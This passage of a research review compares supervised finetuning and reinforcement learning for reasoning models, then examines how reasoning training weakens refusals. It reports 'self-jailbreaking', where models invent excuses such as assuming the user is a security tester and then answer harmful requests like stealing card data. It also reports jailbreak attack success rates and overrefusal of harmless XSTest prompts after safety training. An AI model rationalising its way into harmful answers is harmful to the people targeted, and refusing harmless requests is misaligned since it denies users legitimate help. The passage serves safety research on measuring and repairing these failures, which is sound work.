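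One geometry problem shows the difference between the stages. At step 40, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens without switching to a simpler method. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error, solved the problem a second way, found that the results disagreed, and went back to fix the mistake.

Word counts support this. At step 80, incorrect science responses contained about 27 backtracking expressions, such as "wait" or "try again", per thousand tokens, while correct ones contained 12. By step 640, both had fallen below ten. A model can learn to use these phrases before it learns to backtrack productively.

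A developer can therefore use response length to gauge how far training has progressed, without needing marked answers. Testing is still necessary, because AIME accuracy had already risen by almost ten points at step 20, when responses were near their longest.

The pattern also appeared when the model was trained on 20,480 coding traces instead of mathematics. It then scored 66.9% on code, compared with 55.1% after mathematics training, and still reached 60.3% on AIME. Granite-4.1-8B-Base, which is not a Qwen model, showed the pattern too, falling from 31.6% to 9.6% on science before reaching 50.2%. Instruction following recovered only partially in some models. Over the full run, Granite's score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%, and InternLM2.5-20B's fell from 51.1% to 46.9%.

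### Repetition, coverage and overfitting

Eight passes through the data might help because the model sees each example repeatedly or because it takes more training steps. To separate these explanations, Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model in three ways, each for 640 steps.

| Different examples | Passes | Examples per step | Total examples processed | AIME 2024 | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
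| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | About 20,000 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| About 20,000 | 1 | 32 | About 20,000 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| About 20,000 | 8 | 256 | About 164,000 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

The first two rows can be compared directly because they use the same number of training steps and the same amount of text. Training on 2,500 examples eight times scored 13.7 points higher on AIME and 13.1 points higher on science than training on 20,000 examples once. Models seem to have difficulty learning from long traces in one pass, so someone with limited computing power may do better to repeat a small dataset than to collect a larger one.

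Ren and colleagues take the further gain in the last row as evidence that more varied data also helps. That run had eight times as many different examples, but it also processed eight times as much text in total, so the gain may come partly from the extra computation.

Repetition eventually does harm, but it took a lot to cause a broad decline in these experiments. After 16 passes with a gradually declining learning rate, as in the main run, the model scored 68.7% on AIME and 63.3% on science, about the same as after eight. With a constant learning rate, some scores slipped late in training. Performance dropped broadly only when the researchers also doubled that constant rate. AIME accuracy peaked at 56.7% and ended at 37.0%, and code fell from 51.3% to 30.9%, below the untrained model. Responses also grew longer again, so a long average response can indicate either too much training or too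 little.

### What the examples contain

With the schedule fixed, Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Two contained the mathematics examples, one with their traces and one without. A third paired the same questions with human solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are short, vary in quality and sometimes skip steps. The fourth contained traces for the number game Countdown. The table gives the 14B model's scores in per cent.

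| Training data | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | Broad knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

(Ren and colleagues give the untrained model's science score as 44.1% in one place and 41.8% elsewhere.)

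Traces made the largest difference on reasoning tasks, but they also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests. The data without traces worked better for instruction following and led to higher ratings for open-ended answers, so a developer who mainly wants a helpful assistant may not need the traces.

Training on the human solutions nearly halved the code score. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' low quality, and researchers using such data could easily blame SFT itself. But the human solutions also differ in style from the model-written ones, and Chandra and colleagues' paraphrasing experiments suggest that style can matter separately from quality. This comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of quality.

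The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a game that requires only basic arithmetic. Training on Countdown traces raised AIME accuracy by 27 points, while training on real competition mathematics without traces raised it by 2.3 points. The Countdown traces show a procedure of trying a combination, checking it, abandoning it if it fails, and breaking the target into smaller parts. Ren and colleagues conclude that such a procedure can carry over to other subjects even when the traces contain almost no knowledge of them.

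However, the model seems to need that knowledge already. InternLM2.5-20B-Base is larger than the Qwen model but starts much weaker at mathematics. Training on Countdown raised its score on 500 competition problems only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while training on mathematical traces raised it to 80.3%. The Qwen model may have learned the relevant skills in pretraining, in which case Countdown taught it to use them at length rather than giving it new ones.

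### Why smaller steps help

The size of the steps in a trace also affects whether a model can handle new combinations of subtasks. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks made up of several subtasks, then tested them on new combinations. Models trained only on questions and answers were almost perfect on familiar combinations but failed badly on new ones, even with more than ten million training examples. Training on traces improved generalisation, and finer-grained traces improved it more. Models trained on traces also matched the performance of answer-only models with up to 80% less data.

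*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. No training example has to cover the whole task, as long as the examples cover each step. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by writing the French first.

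Their main result bounds the error on the whole task by the errors on its steps. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each, and the model always writes the token it considers most probable. If it writes a wrong token, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so that token's loss is at least $\log 2$. The average loss over the step's $k$ tokens is then at least $(\log 2)/k$. The probability of a mistake in step $i$ can therefore be no more than $k/\log 2$ times $R_i$, the expected loss on that step. If all the earlier steps are right, the final loss is just the loss on the last step, and otherwise it is at most $B$, the largest loss that a single token can have. Adding up the steps gives

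$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i.$$

Every term on the right concerns a single step, which a model can practise. Splitting a task into smaller steps helps if it makes each step easier or more familiar, but it also adds terms to the sum. The model must also have the information it needs at each step. In experiments on symbolic tasks and school mathematics, Liang and colleagues found that writing out the current state explicitly in the trace was crucial.

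The bound also helps explain why problems longer than any in training are so difficult. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on correct traces got 1.2% of 15-operation problems wrong. If each step had stayed equally easy, it would have got about 2% of 23-operation problems wrong. It got 42% wrong, so the steps must have become harder, perhaps because the model had more quantities to choose from. Liang and colleagues handle such cases with an extra term for the mismatch between the steps in training and those in the new task.

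### How much the starting model matters

Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 base model on the same mathematical traces with the same schedule. Each cell shows the score before and after training, in per cent.

| Model size | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | Instructions | Tokens per science response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 28,200 |
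| 4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 18,800 |
| 8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 14,000 |
| 14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 9,000 |

The smallest model never got past writing very long responses. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit. The researchers also compared how well the 1.7B and 14B models predicted the tokens of 11 training traces. The larger model was better mainly on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a decision about what to do next. The smaller model had learned how to do local calculations better than it had learned when to change its approach.

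The science questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The 1.7B model's score of 9.4% means that it often gave no usable answer. The 4B model also started below chance, so part of its 23-point gain may come from learning to finish and format an answer. The 1.7B model did improve on broad knowledge, from 22.0% to 33.7%. But it did much better on science after training without traces, scoring 27.1% with responses of about 1,800 tokens. Long traces can therefore be the wrong training data for a model this small.

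### What on-policy data preserves

The case for RL is stronger when the aim is to keep abilities that a model already has. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments traced RL's advantage to on-policy data, explain it through the two directions of KL divergence. If $\pi^*$ is the target distribution, minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

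RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a different target, which makes a response $y$ more probable than it was under the original model $\pi_0$ if its reward $r$ is higher:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximising the RL objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, forward KL uses samples from the target, while reverse KL uses samples from the model in training.

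Chen and colleagues used simple bell curves to test whether RL forgets more than SFT. It might, because RL's reverse KL lets a model concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest, while SFT's forward KL penalises it for missing any part. When the model was a single curve, SFT did forget slightly less. To gain 0.9 in overlap with the new task, it lost 0.64 in overlap with the old one, while RL lost 0.70. But when the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, SFT lost 0.12 and RL left the old curve largely intact. A language model has many separate abilities, so the second case is probably closer to reality, although bell curves can only illustrate the mechanism.

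In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. RL again caused less forgetting at the same level of new performance, even without a KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the finetuned model had moved from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

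A stricter test used a small image experiment in which a network had to identify whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer, so there were many perfect solutions, some much closer to the original network than others. A single curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both SFT and RL. When the researchers chose the SFT labels to stay as close as possible to the original network, SFT forgot less than RL. SFT on text from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. The choice of target, rather than the training algorithm, seems to account for most of the difference between SFT and RL.

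Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from wrong attempts as well as correct ones, a rival explanation they attribute to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). They removed the wrong attempts from RL, sampling from the current model and finetuning only on the correct answers, and this method behaved much like GRPO. An off-policy method that used wrong answers behaved like SFT.

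Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the closest to the original model's is the distribution of its own correct answers. SFT on these answers should therefore cause little forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found that it caused more than RL. This may be because several updates on a limited sample push the model past this distribution, towards the particular answers in the sample. Consistent with this, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

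### Which comparisons are fair

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same questions, batch size, response limit and number of updates as their SFT run. They tried two ways of rewarding the response format. SFT scored higher than the better GRPO result on each of three tests: AIME (66.0% vs. 19.7%), code (55.1% vs. 44.0%) and science (63.3% vs. 51.2%). Results on instruction following and other general abilities were mixed.

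They caution that this does not show SFT to be better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. The SFT run also had correct traces from a 32B model, while GRPO had only the 14B model's own attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, started from a similar AIME score and reached 77.9% with RL alone, so 19.7% is not the limit of the method. The weak GRPO run still transferred, gaining 5.0 points on AIME and 9.4 on science.

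The table sets out what each comparison controlled.

| Comparison | Held equal | Important remaining difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, computation | Feedback and repeated attempts in RL, no long traces in SFT | RL did better on changed tasks |
| Ren and colleagues | Starting model, questions, updates | A larger model's traces in SFT, computation | SFT did better on code and science |
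| Shenfeld and colleagues, main test | Starting model, questions, new-task score | Source of the training text | RL forgot less |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT on an RL model's text | Starting model, distribution learned | Training algorithm | About equal forgetting |

Only the last comparison comes close to isolating the algorithm, and there the gap disappears. The others compare whole training recipes, which is fair for a developer choosing between them but can't show that a loss function makes a model memorise or generalise. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, also treats the gap as a data problem and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

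The starting model determines what a test can measure. Ren et al. used base models, which have no instruction training to lose, so their gains on code and science mostly reflect new or newly accessible abilities. Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. used instruction-tuned models and mainly measured losses. Chu et al.'s navigation result is also partly a loss, since the starting checkpoint could already use relative directions. There is therefore stronger evidence that on-policy training protects existing abilities than that SFT fails to build new ones.

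RL also has an advantage when good traces exist but are rare. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Most training examples had short traces and a few had long ones. Next-token prediction alone would need an extreme amount of data or computation to solve the task, but RL afterwards made it learnable. Long responses are more likely to be correct, so rewarding correct answers made the model's responses longer. For a simplified model, the researchers proved that this works unless the share of long examples is exponentially small in the number of bits. Ren and colleagues' dataset avoided the problem because every example had a long trace.

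## Why reasoning training weakens refusals, and how safety traces repair them

Ren and colleagues trained models on long mathematical traces, which raised the models' scores on code and science but also made them more likely to fulfil harmful requests, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. Training on a small number of traces of reasoning about safety can undo most of this damage, but it often reduces the model's reasoning ability somewhat or makes it refuse harmless requests.

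### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, looked for the cause in the traces. One model they studied, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finetuned on 1,000 traces about science, mathematics and puzzles. When asked for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, it first noted in its trace that the request was a problem. It then supposed, with no basis in the prompt, that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, and gave the strategy.

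Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model itself generates the kind of excuse an attacker would normally write into a jailbreak. Other common excuses were that the question was hypothetical, that the user wanted material for a story or a class, that some good might come of the answer, and that the law might allow an exception.

Nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters had attack success rates between 60% and 95% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The models they were built from had rates below 5%. The increase occurred whether developers had used SFT, RL or both. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a success, so a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail qualified. A higher threshold would give lower rates, but the original models were scored the same way.

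Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, so many harmful answers came without a visible excuse. The models had not copied the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for frequent phrases from the excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

Yong and Bach argue that models still recognise harm after reasoning training weakens their refusals. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Yong and Bach therefore argue that the cause is different from forgetting safety training, which is the usual explanation when finetuning on harmless data weakens refusals in ordinary models.

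Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The instructions for detecting self-jailbreaking described a model that understands the harm and rationalises anyway, so the high share of such cases partly reflects those instructions. Every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

### The same questions with and without traces

Yong and Bach compared finished models, which differ from their starting points in many ways. Ren and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They gave harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark to Qwen3-14B-Base and to its two versions trained on the same mathematics, one with traces and one without. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored 5 out of 5, the worst score. They also searched the responses for self-rationalisation, meaning phrases that excuse a harmful answer, such as "for educational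 purposes".

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Attack success rate (%) | Responses with self-rationalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Trained without traces | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Trained with traces | 53.7 | 67.3 |

In two other base models, attack success also rose sharply after training with traces and much less after training without them. The math questions and solutions were identical in both cases, so something about learning to write long traces must be responsible for the difference.

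Ren and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the traces learns to try another approach when one fails, and that when a request is harmful, it works around its own tendency to refuse in the same way. The base model often refused in a single sentence. After training with traces, it typically began with a warning, found a reason to continue, and gave the harmful details surrounded by caveats.

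Across the checkpoints of the run with traces, self-rationalisation and attack success rose and fell together, with a correlation of $r = 0.979$. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes from a handful of checkpoints in one run, and any two quantities that grow during training will be strongly correlated. Responses also became much longer, which leaves more room for a self-rationalising phrase to appear. Ren and colleagues call the correlation descriptive and say that it does not establish a mechanism.

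The run without traces had no such correlation ($r = -0.253$), but its attack success rate barely changed, so there was little variation to correlate with. By the end of that run, self-rationalisation had risen almost fivefold while attack success had risen by only 3.3 points, so a model can write many more excuses without becoming much more harmful. The experiment shows that training on traces weakens refusals, but not that the excuses are the reason.

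### What the excuses change inside the model

To test the excuses directly, Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They instructed the original Qwen model either to help with everything or to refuse everything, and used the difference between its activations in the two cases to find a direction that represents compliance. They found a direction for the perceived harmfulness of a request in the same way. An activation's position along each direction gives a score for compliance or perceived harmfulness.

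They then took 102 traces with self-jailbreaking and measured both scores before and after the excuse. On average, compliance rose by 3.1 and perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9. When they kept everything before the excuse sentence unchanged and had the model rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse, the scores moved by only −0.2 and 0.1.

Yong and Bach also steered the model by changing its activations after the excuse. They replaced the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction for perceived harmfulness and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Without steering, about 90% of the answers accurately outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as $\alpha$ increased. So the excuses change the model's internal assessment of the request, and changing that assessment can restore refusals. This intervention is much better evidence of cause than a correlation,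 though they made most of these measurements on a single model.

The excuses are only part of the explanation, because the training also made the model more inclined to comply before it had written any reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already scored high on compliance, while the original Qwen model scored very low.

### Thinking without retraining

Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which makes it possible to separate the effect of writing a trace from the effect of training on traces. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in four Qwen3 models. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers in all four, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model. These increases are small compared with the changes that Yong and Bach found after training,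 which suggests that training causes most of the loss of safety.

Reasoning training doesn't always weaken refusals. Latif and colleagues also tested the OLMo 3 models, whose developers trained a reasoning version and an ordinary version from the same base model. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the reasoning version 7.6% and the ordinary version 3.9%. The two versions had different training data, so reasoning may not account for the gap between them. Another OLMo 3 model had only RL on mathematics, and its unsafe rate was about four percentage points lower than the base model's on one benchmark and about four points higher on another.

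*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. A developer can therefore build a reasoning model that refuses reliably, but training on mathematics or code alone is unlikely to produce one.

### Traces that reason about safety

The most direct repair is to train the model on traces whose reasoning leads to a refusal. For the credit card request, such a trace might read: "The user wants to steal payment details. This is fraud and would harm the shop's customers, so I should refuse. I could offer advice on protecting card data." Developers usually generate these traces with a stronger reasoning model, discard the bad ones and finetune on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

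The datasets differ in size and in what the traces contain. *SafeChain* (2025) has about 40,000 examples, written by a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *STAR-1* (2025) has only 1,000, and the reasoning in each trace is based on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) collects traces from an existing reasoning model and filters them. *R1-ACT* has 959 examples and uses the same three steps in every trace: understand the request, assess its harm, and decide how to respond.

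A small amount of this data is enough to restore refusals. Yong and Bach added 50 randomly chosen STAR-1 examples to the 1,000 traces used for s1.1-7B and retrained the original Qwen model on the combined set. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on mathematics or science. For a Llama model trained the same way, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

The repaired Qwen model still made excuses for complying (self-jailbreaking) in the traces of about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, so the safety traces seem to have reduced its general willingness to help more than its tendency to make excuses.

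Latif and colleagues needed even fewer prompts and no example traces. They made 30 copies of VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, each with small random changes to the weights. They scored each copy's responses for safety and helpfulness, then moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. With 30 training prompts, this made the model significantly safer and largely preserved its accuracy in mathematics.

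### The cost in reasoning and overrefusal

Safety training can undo some of what reasoning training achieved. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave this cost its name, and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0),$$

and the safety tax is the size of the drop when $\Delta_r$ is negative. In *Safety Tax*, a dataset called DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful requests with a short fixed thought and a refusal, restored safety better than SafeChain but cost more reasoning accuracy.

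Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the safety tax on s1.1-7B with three of these datasets. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests, the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests the model did not refuse. These harmless requests come from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. All figures except the number of examples are percentages.

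| Safety data | Examples | Reasoning | Safe responses | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 18.5 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | – | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | – | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | – | 88.4 | 43.8 |

Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse most harmful requests. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has, which fits Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models still recognise harmful requests. But after ten STAR-1 examples the model also refused 70% of harmless requests, because it had largely learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

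The R1-ACT results suggest that including harmless requests in the training data can reduce overrefusal. The full dataset includes such requests, with traces that assess them and decide to help, and the model trained on it refused only 19% of harmless prompts. The model trained on the ten-example version, which contained only harmful requests, refused 56%. Yong and Bach's main evaluation of their repaired models did not include harmless requests, so those models may also overrefuse somewhat despite their low attack success rates.

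The way safety examples are added also affects reasoning accuracy. When Xie and colleagues finetuned the finished s1.1-7B on 1,000 STAR-1 examples alone, its reasoning accuracy fell by 17 points. Yong and Bach mixed 50 of the same examples into the original reasoning data and found no loss. The smaller number of safety examples may explain part of the difference, but mixing probably also helps, because the model keeps training on mathematics while it learns to refuse.

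*RealSafe-R1* reports a better trade-off between reasoning and safety than *SafeChain* for 8-billion-parameter models. Its model scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.5% for SafeChain's, and had a lower harm score on StrongREJECT (0.00 compared with 0.19). But it also refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts than the DeepSeek model it was trained from.

### Rewriting safety traces in the model's own words

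Chen and colleagues' experiments on forgetting suggest one cause of the tax. Safety traces are usually off-policy because they come from another model. Training on them may pull the model being trained away from its own way of reasoning. *Safety Tax* had already conjectured that safety data closer to the model's own distribution would do less damage.

Xie and colleagues' method, distribution-grounded refinement, makes existing safety data more on-policy. The model to be trained first rewrites each trace, following the instruction "Express this reasoning in your own words", and then rewrites each answer in a similar way. A filter rejects rewrites that are longer than 5,000 tokens or that comment on the rewriting task, and restores the original text. The model then trains on the result with ordinary SFT.

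The table compares the original and rewritten data. WildJailbreak is a collection of harmful requests disguised with thousands of tactics. The 32B model's reasoning scores come from a slightly different set of tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7B model's.

| Model and data | Reasoning before safety training (%) | Reasoning, original data (%) | Reasoning, rewritten data (%) | Safe on WildJailbreak, original data (%) | Safe on WildJailbreak, rewritten data (%) |
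|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal and more than half for R1-ACT, but only 3.4 points for STAR-1. Every model still reasoned worse than before safety training. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also weakened the defence against disguised requests, by almost ten points in the larger model.

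Xie and colleagues claim that a model loses more of its reasoning ability as the distribution shift grows. They first trained the model on 100, 300 and 600 original DirectRefusal examples. With more examples, the model's text became less similar to what it had written before training, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the total at 600 and replaced a growing share of the examples with rewritten ones. Similarity mostly recovered, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

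The second experiment is strong evidence that rewriting helps, because the amount of data stayed the same, but it is weaker evidence about why. Xie and colleagues measured similarity on the model's answers to mathematics problems after training. A model that has become worse at mathematics will write different answers and get more of them wrong, so similarity and accuracy would fall together whatever the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem when studying forgetting by measuring the shift on the new task and the loss on old ones. A comparable test here would measure how improbable the safety traces are under the original model and check whether that predicts the loss of accuracy.

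The numbers are also noisy. Training on 600 original examples gave 16.4% accuracy in one experiment and 29.0% in the other. This 12.6-point gap is much larger than the gain from rewriting STAR-1, but much smaller than the 37-point gain in the second experiment.

Some of the benefit of rewriting may also come from replacing a formula with actual reasoning. Rewriting helped most where the traces were most formulaic. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought and R1-ACT repeats one structure, while STAR-1 already contains longer reasoning about each request.

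Xie and colleagues got their best result with a gentler form of training called QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. After QLoRA training on rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful requests and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly higher than before. The same training on the original data left all three safety scores unchanged, so it apparently taught the model nothing about refusing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the success came from the rewriting and how much from the gentler training.

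### Disguised requests

Most of these safety datasets contain plain harmful requests, but a real attacker is likely to disguise theirs. Yong and Bach tested their repaired models on several kinds of jailbreak that the 50 safety examples did not cover. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | s1.1-7B | Llama reasoning model | s1.1-7B with 50 safety traces | Llama with 50 safety traces |
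|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2 | 81.7 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Requests in the past tense | 88.6 | 89.4 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Prefilled response | 92.1 | 93.8 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 94.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |

The repair carried over to every attack, but it was weakest on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate was three to four times as high as on plain requests. More data of the same kind hardly helped. A model trained on the full STAR-1 dataset, with 20 times as many examples, still had an attack success rate of 21.4% on WildJailbreak and 7.8% on StrongREJECT. SafeChain's rates on the same two benchmarks were 47.0% and 22.3%, despite its much larger dataset.

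The size of this weakness depends on how researchers measure it. Xie and colleagues used a different judge and found that 51% of s1.1-7B's responses to WildJailbreak were unsafe before safety training, while Yong and Bach's figure for the same model was 91%. After training on STAR-1, the model gave unsafe responses to 4.4% of WildJailbreak prompts and 0.3% of StrongREJECT prompts. But it also refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and a model that cautious will refuse many disguised harmful requests without recognizing that they are harmful.

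Both studies still found STAR-1 training less effective against disguised requests than against plain ones. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training has to include adversarial material. In their comparison, RECAP had the lowest rate on WildJailbreak, at 11.3%. RECAP is Peng and colleagues' method for training a model to recover from flawed openings.

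## Training models to recover from flawed reasoning

The safety traces in datasets such as STAR-1 contain correct reasoning throughout, so a model trained on them gets no practice at noticing when its reasoning has gone wrong. Recovery training provides that practice. The developer either makes the model continue from a flawed opening and rewards it for ending well, or finetunes it on traces that contain a mistake and its correction. The potential benefit depends on how well reasoning models already recover without this training.

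### Disturbing a model's own trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems that every model could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered it, and had the model continue it eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

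The table shows their seven interventions applied to the question about twelve pens at £2 for three. The last column gives the median change, across the nine models, in the length of the model's own trace.

| Intervention | What the model continues from | Change in length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Wait, £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 4 sets of 3. | +6 |
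| Paraphrase of the whole trace | A set of 3 pens costs £2, so the total depends on the number of sets. | −37 |
| Random characters | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. W5aiqt, £2 b%uyls 3 pzen4s. | +18 |
| Wikipedia text | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. The Danube flows through ten countries. | +158 |
| Wrong step | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Wait, £2 buys 3 pens. 12 pens make 3 sets, which cost £6. | +16 |
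| Invented fact | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Pens sold in sets always cost £1 more each. | +20 |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24. Okay, so I need to explain how bees make honey. | +35 |

Most models recovered almost every time, including on science and logic problems. Early interventions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. When the researchers inserted five wrong steps at intervals in the same trace, the two strongest models still answered more than 99% of the problems correctly. The conditions were favourable, though, because even the 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve every problem, and most interventions left the model's earlier, correct steps in place.

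Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share jumped after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrased text, by contrast, contained about half the usual amount of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style. Their accuracy fell more consistently after paraphrasing than after any other intervention.

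Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important recovery mechanism. The paraphrasing result alone can't establish this, because paraphrasing was also the only intervention that changed the whole trace. They tested it more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each intervention. On logic problems disturbed 10% of the way through the reasoning, this helped most after an opening on an unrelated subject, raising the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 after a paraphrase and about one after a wrong step or an invented fact.

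Recovery can also make reasoning traces much longer. In an extreme case, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces grew by 665% after Wikipedia text was inserted. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote at least 330% more after every intervention, even when the inserted text was a correct step from another model, so fixing errors can't explain all of its added length.

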